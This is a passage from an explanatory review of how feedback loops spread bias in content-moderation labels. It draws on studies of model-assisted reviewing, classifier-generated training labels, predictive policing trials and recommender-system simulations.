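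Hiding the model's output from reviewers would keep their labels independent, but reviewers would lose any help it gives. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, tested a language model that highlighted relevant passages for reviewers at Google. Precision (the share of posts marked violating that were) and recall (the share of violations that reviewers caught) both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. The researchers warned that such help could bias reviewers towards agreeing with the model. A platform could keep the help for everyday decisions and collect a separate set of labels from reviewers who don't see the model's output.

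### Suggestions in disputes between unequal parties

A suggestion can reduce one of a reviewer's biases and increase another. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied this using 100 real disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform similar to Yelp. They treated merchants as the more powerful party because merchants usually have more resources and know the platform's rules better.

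The researchers made altered versions of each dispute. Most added one detail to one party's statement, such as a reference to platform rules, a threat, an offer of compensation or technical language. Fifty participants each judged 70 disputes, choosing on a five-point scale which party to support. Half worked alone, and half also saw a suggestion supposedly written by AI. The researchers had actually written the suggestions from the verdicts and reasons of Dianping users who had voted on the original disputes.

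Participants who worked alone leaned towards merchants in the unaltered disputes, but the lean narrowly missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance. Five of the ten kinds of alteration moved them significantly towards the merchant: threats, compensation, technical language, extra length and references to rules. Threats had this effect even when the customer made them. One participant explained that a customer's threat seemed emotional, while a merchant's seemed "normal or official".

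The suggestions weakened four of these five effects, and the effect of technical language was no longer statistically significant. Support for the customer was higher among participants who saw suggestions than among those who worked alone, by 12.1 percentage points in disputes with a threat and 6.4 points in disputes with an offer of compensation.

But references to rules became more persuasive with suggestions, which raised support for the merchant in those disputes by 8.3 points. A new bias also appeared when the researchers added a web link that led nowhere. One participant trusted such links more "given the verification by AI", although the verdicts behind the suggestions came from people who had never seen the link.

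The wording of the suggestions mattered too. Reasons against one party's case moved participants significantly towards the customer, but reasons in favour of a party's case had no significant effect. A platform could therefore change its reviewers' decisions by rewriting explanations, even if the model's verdicts stayed the same.

This was a small experiment with many comparisons. The paper also prints the same test statistic for three effects of different sizes, so at least two of those figures are probably misprints. Because the participants who worked alone received no advice, the results can't separate the effect of believing that advice came from AI from the effect of reading sensible advice. Deciding who is right in a dispute also differs from deciding whether a post breaks a rule. Still, a similar effect in moderation could benefit organized groups that quote a platform's rules in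 their reports.

### A limit on bias from model-made labels

If a platform stores a classifier's outputs as labels, each new version can learn to repeat the previous version's mistakes. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, calculated how large this effect can become. In each round of their model, engineers add m new labels from people and k labels from the current classifier to the existing data, then retrain the classifier.

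Let δ (delta) be the most that a classifier's bias can differ from the bias in its training data. For example, if 10% of a group's posts in the training data are labelled violating and the classifier marks 11% as violating, the difference is one percentage point. Taori and Hashimoto prove that, however often the engineers retrain, the classifier's average bias will differ from that of the original human labels by no more than:

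(m + k) ÷ m × δ

With 20,000 human labels and 80,000 classifier labels per round, the limit is 5δ. If δ is one percentage point and people label 10% of a group's posts as violating, the classifier will never mark more than 15% of them on average.

The five comes from a balance between the two kinds of label. Suppose the bias has stopped growing, and the training data is x points more biased than the original human labels. A classifier trained on it adds up to δ, so its own labels are x + δ points more biased. New human labels add no extra bias, and the classifier supplies 80% of the new data. The training data therefore stays the same when:

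x = 0.8 × (x + δ)

This gives x = 4δ, so the limit on the classifier's extra bias is 5δ. The limit exists because the new human labels keep bringing the data back towards the starting point. With only 5,000 human labels and 95,000 from the classifier, it rises to 20δ, and with no new human labels there is no limit.

The proof depends on conditions that moderation often doesn't meet. People must keep labelling as they did at the start, without being swayed by the classifier, but a warning changed the decisions of Wikipedia's volunteers. Both people and the classifier must label random samples from the same unchanging mix of posts, but platforms choose posts by score and users change how they write. The difference δ also must not grow with the dataset. Even if all these conditions hold, the limit covers only the bias that retraining adds, so any bias the original reviewers had remains.

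The limit is useful only if δ is small. Taori and Hashimoto describe photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses. People have labelled two-thirds of these women as nurses, but a classifier that always picks the more likely label calls all of them nurses. The difference is 33 percentage points, and five times that is more than 100%, so the formula rules nothing out. A classifier that randomly labelled two-thirds of the women as nurses would add no bias on average. A removal threshold has the same all-or-nothing effect on posts that a moderation classifier cannot distinguish.

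Experiments confirmed how much δ matters. In each of the following cases, the model supplied 80% of the new labels:

- In a set of images of which half showed dogs, the share that the classifier labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. Its overall accuracy improved at the same time, so a platform that watched only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.
- In photographs of activities such as cooking, people had labelled about 70% of the subjects as female. The first classifier labelled 90% as female, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97%. For activities that people associated more with men, the bias grew in the other direction.
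- In a text-generation test, the average number of quotation marks in a passage rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which was above the calculated limit. The researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone, and the method used to generate text gave no guarantee that δ would stay that low.

None of these experiments involved moderation decisions, but they show that a platform can't use the ratio of human to model labels to predict how much bias to expect. The same ratio produced almost no change in one case and near-total bias in another.

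### Language models that produce the labels

In the study by Thomas and colleagues, Google tested a language model as a partial replacement for reviewers. The model screened a live review queue covering more than 20 policies and decided 41.5% of cases automatically, so reviewers could concentrate on the rest. The model recognized 95.1% of violations.

Suppose such a queue holds 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. The model clears 4,150 posts, including 49 violations. If the platform stores all the cleared posts as permitted, only 1.2% of those labels are wrong. But the 49 mistakes are exactly the violations that the model can't recognize, and a classifier trained on these labels will learn to miss them too.

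TikTok has gone further with a system that labels videos for problems such as sexually suggestive content and clickbait, described in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The system began with a large model trained on one to five million human-labelled videos for each problem. It accepts a label automatically if the model's score is very high or very low, and sends the remaining videos to people.

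TikTok uses these labels to train the smaller, faster models that enforce its rules, and to estimate how common each problem is. The labels don't directly cause TikTok to remove a video, and the enforcement models have their own review and appeal process. But if the labelling model consistently overlooks one kind of violation, the enforcement models may overlook it too, and TikTok will underestimate how common it is.

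Chen and colleagues calculated that a model could replace up to 27% of human labelling for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate advertising without lowering overall quality. If a model supplies 85% of the labels, the multiplier in Taori and Hashimoto's formula is 6.7. The formula assumes that people label a random sample, but TikTok's reviewers mostly see videos on which the model's confidence is low, so they have few chances to correct mistakes it made with high confidence.

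TikTok has some protection against this. Staff check a sample of the automatically accepted labels at the same rate as human ones. When an appeal shows that a label was wrong, the corrected label goes back into the training data. TikTok's public descriptions of its moderation had not made clear whether this happened. Error rates differ between languages, according to the paper.

Chen and colleagues describe a labelling model that learns from people and passes its labels on to enforcement models. Any bias in those labels would spread to the enforcement models, but it would not grow with each round. It could grow if engineers later retrained the labelling model on its own accepted labels.

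The model also influences cases that people review. For more subjective problems, two people used to label each video, and a third settled any disagreement. The model now replaces one of the first two. Suppose it always marks a certain kind of harmless dance video as violating, while each reviewer does so 40% of the time. Three reviewers working independently would mark the video as violating 35% of the time. With the model replacing one of them, only one reviewer needs to agree with it, so the figure rises to 64%. This assumes that reviewers don't know the model's label. If they do and tend to follow it, the figure would be higher.

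Adding more models wouldn't solve this, because a vote can't correct a mistake that the models share. Chen and colleagues considered having two or more models vote, but found that the models usually gave the same label.

### Can a written policy replace reviewers' habits?

Some developers try to avoid biased labels by having a language model apply the written policy directly. This doesn't require thousands of the platform's past decisions, so the model has less opportunity to learn the reviewers' habits.

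*CoPE* offers some evidence that this can work. Its developers trained the model on the same posts under contradictory policies, so it had to use the policy text rather than learn what moderators usually remove. On hate speech, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91%, compared with 87% for the much larger GPT-4o. It scored just 73% on harassment, and the developers tested it only in American English.

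Human judgments and another model's tendencies still shaped CoPE's training data. A tool based on GPT-4 produced most of the labels. The developers ran it with two wordings of each policy, and people reviewed the posts where the results differed. If the tool misread a dialect the same way under both wordings, this check would not have caught the mistake.

The method also requires policies clear enough for people to agree on almost every case. The developers left out rules that depend on the author's intentions or on information outside the post. A post that greets a friend with a reclaimed slur would be hard to judge without such rules, because the decision depends on both intent and outside information.

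TikTok's results suggest that written guidelines alone aren't enough for some problems. When Chen and colleagues gave a model the full guidelines on sexually suggestive content, it found only 22% of the violating videos in their test. It found 48% after they split the guidelines into 17 shorter rules, and 65% after they added examples chosen by experts. The best version found 75%, but it also used the older model trained on human labels. Much of the improvement came from adding human judgments.

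Expert examples may be more carefully chosen than ordinary reviewers' decisions, but they give a few people a lot of influence. TikTok used 96 examples for sexually suggestive content, while the older model used millions of labels. A bias in a set that small could affect every video the system labels, although it would be much easier to find and correct.

A written policy has an advantage over old labels because the platform can change a rule without waiting for new reviewer decisions, and can test whether the model applies the rule equally to different groups. But the model may still reflect assumptions from its earlier training, and the gap for women in Wang and Song's tests persisted despite a clear definition.

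Someone also has to decide what the policy means in difficult cases. One of TikTok's rules on clothing had a 26-word definition that was hard for the model to apply, so staff expanded it to nearly 1,000 words. The people who write such explanations now make many of the choices that reviewers used to make case by case. Outsiders could examine those choices more easily than millions of separate decisions if the platform published the text.

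## Evidence from predictive policing

Nobody appears to have measured the feedback loop on a live moderation platform, so the closest field evidence comes from predictive policing, the patrol-planning software that the urn model represents. Researchers have tested this software for feedback loops and racial bias in simulations and in working police departments, and some of their results seem to contradict each other.

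Most of this work concerns PredPol, a company founded in 2012. Its software divides a city into squares 500 feet (about 150 metres) wide and highlights those where it expects the most crime. It uses only the type, time and place of past crimes. Each square's predicted crime rate is:

usual rate + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here θ (theta) is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off in the model, and ω (omega) determines how quickly that effect fades. The idea comes from research on earthquake aftershocks. Suppose a square's usual rate is 0.05 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A newly recorded crime raises the predicted rate to 0.07, and half of the increase disappears within a week. The formula doesn't include how long officers spent in the square, so the model can't distinguish a place with more crime from a place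 where police looked harder.

### Simulations with Oakland's drug records

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because health surveys provide a separate estimate of drug use. They combined a national survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's, and estimated that people used drugs at similar rates across the city. Yet two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

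The algorithm reproduced this pattern when it chose squares for extra patrols on each day of 2011. Black residents would have faced those patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups.

To look for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would uncover 20% more crime in the chosen squares, and added those crimes to the records. The algorithm's predictions became increasingly concentrated in the squares it was already targeting. Because the 20% was assumed, the simulation shows how the algorithm responds to extra recorded crime, but not how much extra crime real patrols uncover.

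The study didn't use any predictions PredPol had given to police (The Markup, 2021). The company said it did not forecast drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. However, *Human in the Loop*, Isaac's (2018) doctoral dissertation, quotes an email in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company predicted.

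Lum answered other critics in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The Oakland records included incidents that didn't lead to an arrest, and Lum argues that any unevenly collected records, including reports from the public, would cause the same problem. This is a convincing argument that the software will copy a bias, but reports from the public create a feedback loop only if patrols change what people report.

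Ensign and colleagues used the same Oakland data in their urn model. The survey estimates implied 3.69 drug incidents a day in the area with the most police records and 2.82 in the area with the second most, so a fair split would send 56.7% of patrols to the first area. When the model learned only from crimes that officers discovered, it eventually sent all patrols to the first area.

The error was much smaller when the model gave discovered and reported crimes equal weight. Under the urn formula, the first area's share is about 60%, assuming that residents' reports accurately reflect the amount of crime in each area.

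Ensign and colleagues also ran 300 year-long simulations of PredPol's own algorithm. The split of patrols varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct figure. The finding that every patrol ends up in one area therefore comes from the urn model, while the PredPol simulations show only that the algorithm's predictions were unreliable.

### Bias without arrests, and hot spots without bias

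*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues (2021) that used no arrest data. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crimes in Bogotá, adjusted them to match how often people in each district became victims, and deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They then tested a simple moving-average model and a model similar to PredPol's. Both placed fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, whatever the actual crime rate.

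If two districts each have 100 burglaries, and victims report 60 in one and 30 in the other, a model trained on the reports will predict twice as much crime in the first. Better patrols or fairer officers would not correct those records. The experiment didn't simulate patrols, so it demonstrates bias in the original data but not a feedback loop.

Chapman and colleagues (2022) showed that a feedback loop can start without biased data. They scattered artificial crimes at random and sent simulated police to the ten areas that PredPol's algorithm ranked highest. Hot spots had formed after 48 simulated days, but none appeared when the researchers removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues, who also summarize this work, suggest that the limit of ten areas may have contributed as much as the algorithm did, because police would have skipped some areas even if all of them had scored the same.

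### A randomized trial in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used field data instead of simulations, analysing arrests from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013.

Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. The researchers chose at random whether PredPol's algorithm or a police analyst selected that day's boxes, and officers did not know which. The algorithm was meant to predict burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and it learned from crimes reported by the public rather than from arrests.

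The ethnic mix of people arrested was almost the same on both kinds of day. Black people made up 41.0% of the Black, Latino and white people arrested on analyst days and 40.6% on algorithm days. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 70% of the time (p = 0.70). Total arrests did not change significantly in any division.

Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled. The table adjusts North Hollywood's figures because it had fewer algorithm days than analyst days.

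| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst days | Arrests in boxes, algorithm days | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, analyst days | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm's accuracy. Its boxes contained more crime, and arrests per reported crime did not rise significantly anywhere and fell in Foothill.

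The reassuring result for whole divisions could hide a substantial bias inside the boxes, because even on algorithm days only 6% of arrests took place there. Within the boxes, arrests of Black people rose from 82 to 182 (122%), of Latino people from 67 to 112 (67%) and of white people from 20 to 32 (60%). The difference between groups wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.40), but with so few arrests the trial could easily have missed a real one.

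Isaac reanalysed the figures and concluded that PredPol may have disproportionately increased arrests of Black people in the boxes. That conclusion is weaker than it looks because Isaac converted the arrests into rates per 100,000 residents and then applied tests designed for actual counts. This makes a small sample look like a large one, especially in Foothill, where the number of Black people arrested in the boxes rose from two to nine.

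The dissertation makes a more useful criticism of the kinds of arrest the trial counted. In each division, offences such as loitering and drug possession made up between 35% and 41% of arrests in the department's data, a far larger share than the property crimes PredPol was trying to predict in Foothill. Including them makes sense for studying how patrols affect residents, but it means the trial can't show whether bias was greater in arrests where officers had more discretion.

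Both sides had a stake in the result. Isaac says that Brantingham and Mohler turned their research into PredPol in January 2012, while the trial was under way. Isaac himself had co-written the Oakland study.

The trial could not have detected a long-term feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same divisions, so any change patrols made to the crime records would have affected both kinds of map. The longest of the three experiments also lasted only 239 days. Brantingham and colleagues warn that their results might not hold for software that learns from arrests or from crimes that officers have discretion to pursue.

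### What happened when boxes dropped off the map

Officers in Los Angeles had designated areas, called boxes, to patrol every day, so the trial compared two ways of choosing boxes. It couldn't measure how being designated a box affects a place. Jabri (2023) studied that effect in *Algorithmic Policing*, in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people.

On 20 November 2019, its police added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes PredPol used to choose boxes for the day shift, which moved some of the boxes. The software kept calculating the old boxes without showing them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare boxes on officers' maps with similar boxes that would have been there without the change.

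Serious property and violent crime fell by about 2.9 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or roughly 30%. Crime also fell when Jabri included the surrounding squares, so offenders did not seem to have simply moved there.

The effects on racial disparities were mixed. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, while arrests of Black people showed no clear change. This widened the gap, and the difference was statistically significant when Jabri included the surrounding squares (p = 0.019). In traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion, arrests of Black people appeared to rise, but the evidence was weaker. For burglary and vehicle theft, Jabri found no detectable racial difference.

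These results also show that feedback can either reduce or increase later patrols. If patrols deter burglary, a box produces fewer burglary records and its predicted risk falls, so officers eventually go elsewhere. But calls about gunshots, which PredPol also learned from, rose by about 0.6 per 1,000 boxes, more than doubling the rate Jabri would otherwise have expected. Officers may have heard shots themselves, or residents may have been more willing to call with police nearby. Officers would keep returning to boxes where such records increased.

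In this jurisdiction, the fall in serious crime was about five times as large as the rise in gunshot calls, so the software's records of patrolled boxes probably shrank overall, which would weaken the loop. A department that trained the software on traffic stops could get the opposite result. Jabri had no data on where officers went, and the study covers a single jurisdiction over about nine months.

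### Baltimore and the choice of comparison

Police already chose places to patrol before they had predictive software, so it matters whether the software is worse than the older method. That method, hot-spot policing, sends officers to places with many past crimes. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's algorithm with two versions of hot-spot policing in a simulation of Baltimore that ran for 300 days from January 2019. One version used a month of records and the other used at least a year.

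They ran each method under eight sets of conditions, varying the number of officers (40 or 400), the type of crime (all crimes or only aggravated assault) and whether the public reported any crimes. In the runs with reports, the public reported 40% of crimes in every neighbourhood. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the neighbourhood they patrolled. Two officers would therefore detect 75% of crimes there, and none would be detected in a neighbourhood with no officers.

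On average, PredPol did better than hot-spot policing. It detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight conditions. It also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in five conditions when the researchers compared shares of police, and in six when they compared police with crime.

But PredPol's bias grew faster on most measures. Its patrols became more unequal between neighbourhoods in all eight conditions, compared with six for the one-month method and three for the method with the longer history. The racial gap in shares of police usually changed fastest under the one-month method. Semsar and colleagues therefore warn that PredPol could lose its advantage over a longer period.

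The direction of the bias depended on which crime records PredPol used. With records of aggravated assault, it increasingly favoured Black neighbourhoods for patrols. With records of all crimes, it usually shifted towards white neighbourhoods and over-policed several of them, including Mount Vernon and Canton, meaning that each one's share of police exceeded its share of recorded crime.

That definition is the study's main weakness, because it treats the city's crime records as complete. Suppose a neighbourhood has 10% of a city's crime but 20% of its recorded crime because police have always watched it closely. If it receives 20% of patrols, that is fair by the Baltimore study's definition, but Lum and Isaac would say the neighbourhood received twice its share. The simulation also assumed that patrols do not deter crime.

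### Why the studies seem to disagree

The researchers asked different questions, as the table shows.

| Study | Records used | Comparison | Main outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lum and Isaac, Oakland | Drug crimes known to police | Drug use estimated from a survey | Who faces extra patrols | One simulated year |
| Brantingham and colleagues, Los Angeles | Burglary and car crime reported by the public | Boxes chosen by an analyst | Who officers arrest | 167 to 239 days |
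| Jabri, unnamed jurisdiction | Serious crimes and gunshot calls | Similar squares not on the map | Crime and arrests | About nine months |
| Semsar and colleagues, Baltimore | Reported and detected crimes | Hot-spot policing | How police are distributed | 300 simulated days |

These results can all be true. Software trained on drug records can concentrate patrols in Black neighbourhoods, while software trained on burglary reports leads to about the same mix of arrests as an analyst's map. Both the software and the analyst may still send more police to a neighbourhood than its crime justifies. The Los Angeles trial would not reveal this, because it only compared the two.

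Officers may also behave differently because they know they are in a box. Isaac cites a Los Angeles police commander who observed that officers felt "hyper-alert" in the boxes. In the trial, officers had boxes on both kinds of day, so any such effect would largely cancel out. In Jabri's comparison, only one set of squares was on the map, so the effect would show up in the results.

A comparison based on police records can hide bias too. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) examined four tools that estimate whether a person will reoffend. Among people with similar arrest records, the tools scored Black people 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than white people. When the researchers added estimates of offences that had not led to arrest, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 points. The larger figures depend on survey estimates,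 but they illustrate how a tool can look fairer when testers judge it by the same kind of record it learned from.

### What carries over to moderation

As in the urn model, calls to the police correspond to user reports, and arrests made on patrol correspond to proactive detections. The Bogotá experiment therefore supports the concern that unequal user reports can bias a classifier even if reviewers make no mistakes. The Oakland simulations are more relevant to platforms that train on violations their own classifiers found.

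Policing and content moderation differ greatly in how much they draw on reports from the public and how much on their own detection. Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, cite research in which victims or witnesses made about 80% of crime reports and police at the scene made about 6%. On TikTok, automated detection accounted for over 97% of the videos removed in the second quarter of 2026.

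In the urn example from the section on retraining, reports alone gave community B 62.0% of the review effort. B's share would settle at 62.2% if proactive detections supplied 6% of the new records, and at 93.8% if they supplied 97%. TikTok's figure describes removals, not training data, so this isn't an estimate for TikTok. But it suggests that reassuring results from software trained mainly on calls to the police may not apply to a platform that relies on proactive detection.

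The type of violation probably matters in moderation as well. For a field experiment in Pittsburgh, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) predicted only serious violent crimes, because reports of these depend less on whether police are nearby. Some violations on platforms are comparable, such as impersonation, where the person harmed has a strong reason to complain. Rules against hateful or offensive language leave more to a reviewer's judgment, and many violations may be found only if the platform looks for them, so these rules probably carry a higher risk of a runaway loop.

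Deterrence is harder to transfer from policing to content moderation. A patrol car can prevent a burglary because the burglar sees it, and the resulting drop in recorded crime can weaken the feedback loop. Users don't see a reviewer open a post. They do notice removals, and some may stop breaking the rules, but others rephrase their posts or leave. A platform therefore can't assume that closer scrutiny of a community will reduce its recorded violations the way patrols reduced serious crime in Jabri's study.

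Public reports aren't independent of enforcement in policing or content moderation. Isaac cites a study of 26 American cities which found that a 10% increase in police per resident was associated with a 1.54% increase in the rate at which people reported household thefts. In Milwaukee, residents of minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. If users similarly stop reporting, a platform loses the records that limit its feedback loop.

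The policing simulations may understate the problem for moderation in two ways. First, they generally assume that every recorded crime is real, so bias affects only where police look. In moderation, a reviewer can also label a permitted post as violating, and the next classifier can learn that mistake. Second, PredPol's predictions apply to particular map squares, so extra records from one part of Oakland don't raise the predicted risk in a similar neighbourhood across the city. A classifier learns from words, so if it learns to flag a dialect as abuse from one community's posts, it can do the same wherever people use that dialect.

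Lum and Isaac had to estimate hidden drug use from a national survey, whereas a platform can have reviewers label unreported posts. But the platform would miss a feedback loop if it copied the Los Angeles design by alternating two classifiers from day to day and retraining both on the combined results.

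## Evidence from recommender systems

Social media platforms also run recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos each person sees. These systems have their own feedback loop, because people can respond only to what a system shows them, and engineers train its next version on those responses. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes a resulting problem called exposure bias, in which a missing click may mean that the person dislikes the item or never saw it. Treating every unclicked item as disliked is the same mistake as labeling every unreported post as permitted.

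Most of the evidence on this loop comes from simulations. According to *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), simulations are still the main way to study long-term effects when researchers can't experiment on a live platform.

### Repeated training and growing sameness

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 people with fixed tastes. Ten new items appeared at each step, and each person chose one item, favouring those they expected to like and those near the top of their list. The researchers compared four common recommendation methods with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on people's true tastes. They ran each simulation ten times. The paper gives the length of each run as 1,000 steps, but the training schedules it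 describes add up to 100.

The researchers trained each method either once, after 50 steps, or repeatedly, at every step after the first ten. To measure how similar people's choices were, they paired people with similar profiles and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If two people have each chosen 40 items and 10 are the same, the result is 10 ÷ 70, or 14%. If 20 are the same, it is 20 ÷ 60, or 33%.

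When the recommender systems were trained only once, people's choices became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, all four methods kept making choices more alike, without a matching increase in how much people enjoyed them. People's tastes never changed, so the recommendations caused the extra similarity. Testing after one round of training would have missed this effect, and could miss a similar one in a moderation classifier.

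Later simulations used real purchase records. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found that recommendations on a simulated Amazon made each person's purchases more varied but concentrated total demand on a few popular products. The same team partly revised this finding in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026). They retrained eight recommender systems every month for two simulated years, using data from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm, and varied how often people followed recommendations, from never to always.

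At the end of the simulation, customers who followed recommendations more often generally had more varied choices, but variety fell over time regardless of how often they followed recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the decline to the feedback loop. That can't be the whole explanation, because variety also fell when nobody followed any recommendations. The simulated customers' own habits must have contributed, since 40% of the options they considered came from their most frequent past choices.

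The effect on total demand, measured with the Gini coefficient, varied widely. The coefficient is 0 if every item sells equally and close to 1 if one item accounts for nearly all sales. With one system, the coefficient on Amazon was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. On Last.fm the differences were small, so knowing that a system has a feedback loop is not enough to predict how much bias it will produce. In both datasets, concentration grew more slowly over time, which suggests that it would level off.

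### Unequal effects on users

In Chaney and colleagues' simulations, the people who benefited least from recommendations tended to become most like their nearest match. The researchers suggest that a simplified model may represent unusual tastes poorly. A moderation classifier could similarly do worst on a dialect that differs from most of its training data.

*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) looked directly at a minority group. The researchers started with about a million film ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users. Men had supplied 75% of the ratings. In each of 20 rounds, simulated users picked films from their recommendations, and the researchers added these picks to the users' profiles and retrained the system.

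With all three algorithms tested, the system came to recommend fewer different films, and those films were more popular on average. Women's recorded tastes moved further from their starting point than men's did, and they moved towards the average for all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings.

Mansoury and colleagues explain the growth in popularity with a short calculation. Suppose the data contain D ratings, engineers add K new ones, and the recommended films are more popular than the existing data by θ. Average popularity then rises by:

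K × θ ÷ (D + K)

If a system adds 100,000 new ratings to 1,000,000 old ones, and the recommended films have on average 50 more ratings each than the films already in the data, the average popularity rises by about 4.5 ratings per film. The next round starts from this higher average. The average keeps rising only if the system always recommends films more popular than those already in its data, which the calculation assumes.

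The simulation probably exaggerates the effect on women. Simulated users chose films by their position in the list, so a woman couldn't skip a popular film because she disliked it. Women also began with shorter profiles, averaging 144 ratings compared with 174 for men. If everyone added 20 films, the new films would make up 12% of the average woman's profile and 10% of the average man's. Women's profiles would therefore tend to change more even if the recommendations suited both groups equally well.

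### When interests drift to extremes

Recommendations might also change people's tastes. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled a user whose interest in an item rises by a small step after a click and falls by the same step if the user sees the item but doesn't click. An interest of 0 is neutral, and the chance of a click is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−interest))

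At an interest of 1, the chance is 73%. With a step of 0.01, interest therefore rises on average by 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27) = 0.0046. At an interest of −1, it falls by the same amount, so mild likes and dislikes both tend to grow stronger.

Jiang and colleagues prove that a user's interest in an item will eventually move towards one extreme or the other if three main conditions hold. The system must keep showing the item indefinitely, no single change in interest can exceed a fixed size, and strong likes and dislikes must each keep growing by at least some minimum amount on average.

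In a simulation, a user saw five of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps. Every system except random recommendation soon narrowed its choices to about five items. The user's interests drifted fastest under systems with perfect knowledge of the user, so better predictions made the drift worse. Random recommendations slowed the drift but didn't stop it.

For about half the simulated items, a click lowered interest instead of raising it. Under the model's own formula, interest in those items tends to return to neutral, so the paper's claim that interest in every item goes to an extreme is wrong. The drift depends on how people react to what they see, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe interests directly.

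Evidence from real users is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of MovieLens records in which both the recommended films and the films people watched became less diverse over time. They also cite a 2015 study of Facebook that found users' own choices mattered more than the algorithm in creating echo chambers. In Barlacchi and colleagues' 2026 review of field research, recommendations widened people's choices in some studies and narrowed them in others. One large experiment found no short-term effect on political attitudes. Field experiments are usually short, so they could miss changes that build up over many rounds of retraining.

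### Five kinds of loop

Some of these disagreements may arise because researchers use "feedback loop" for different processes. Pagan and colleagues distinguish five kinds of loop, according to which part of the system a decision affects. They simulated each kind with two groups of users and a system that decided whether to recommend an item.

| Kind of loop | What the decision changes | Result in the simulation | Possible counterpart in moderation |
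|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the platform | One group shrank to 9% of users and stayed there | People leave after the platform removes their permitted posts |
| Individual | People themselves | Interests became polarized | A removal makes someone more careful or more hostile |
| Feature | The recorded information used to make predictions | An initial error about one group disappeared | Each decision updates an account's record of violations |
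| Model | Which examples enter the training data | Predictions improved much later for one group | Reviewers label only posts that someone selected |
| Outcome | The result that the system later records | Predictions moved away from people's true interests | A warning makes a reviewer more likely to mark a post as violating |

The feature loop reduced bias. The system initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but new clicks gradually corrected the estimate, bringing the average error close to zero after 50,000 steps. The sampling loop, by contrast, left the smaller group with little chance of recovering.

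The feature loop worked well because clicks gave accurate information about interest. In moderation, reviewer errors can keep an account's recorded violation rate too high. Suppose an account's record shows 20 violations in 100 posts, although only 5% of its posts break the rules. If reviewers correctly judge 400 more typical posts, they add 20 violations and the recorded rate falls to 8%. If they also wrongly mark 10% of the permitted posts as violations, they add 58 violations and the rate falls only to 15.6%. With more reviews at the same error rate, it would approach 14.5%, almost three times the true rate.

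Several loops can operate at once, and a remedy for one may not affect the others. Labelling a random selection of posts would weaken the model loop, but it wouldn't bring back users who had left or make reviewers independent if they could still see the classifier's warnings.

### How ranking affects user reports

Recommender systems also affect moderation directly, because a post's ranking helps determine who sees it and can report it. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) explains that user reports and an automatic rule-based tool fill Reddit moderators' review queue. A post that few people see is therefore less likely to reach a moderator through a report, and its label is less likely to enter any training data built from the queue.

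Platforms sometimes reduce a post's audience on purpose. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) describes down-ranking, in which a potentially harmful post might appear 100 places lower in a feed without being deleted. This can limit harm, but it also leaves fewer people who might report the post.

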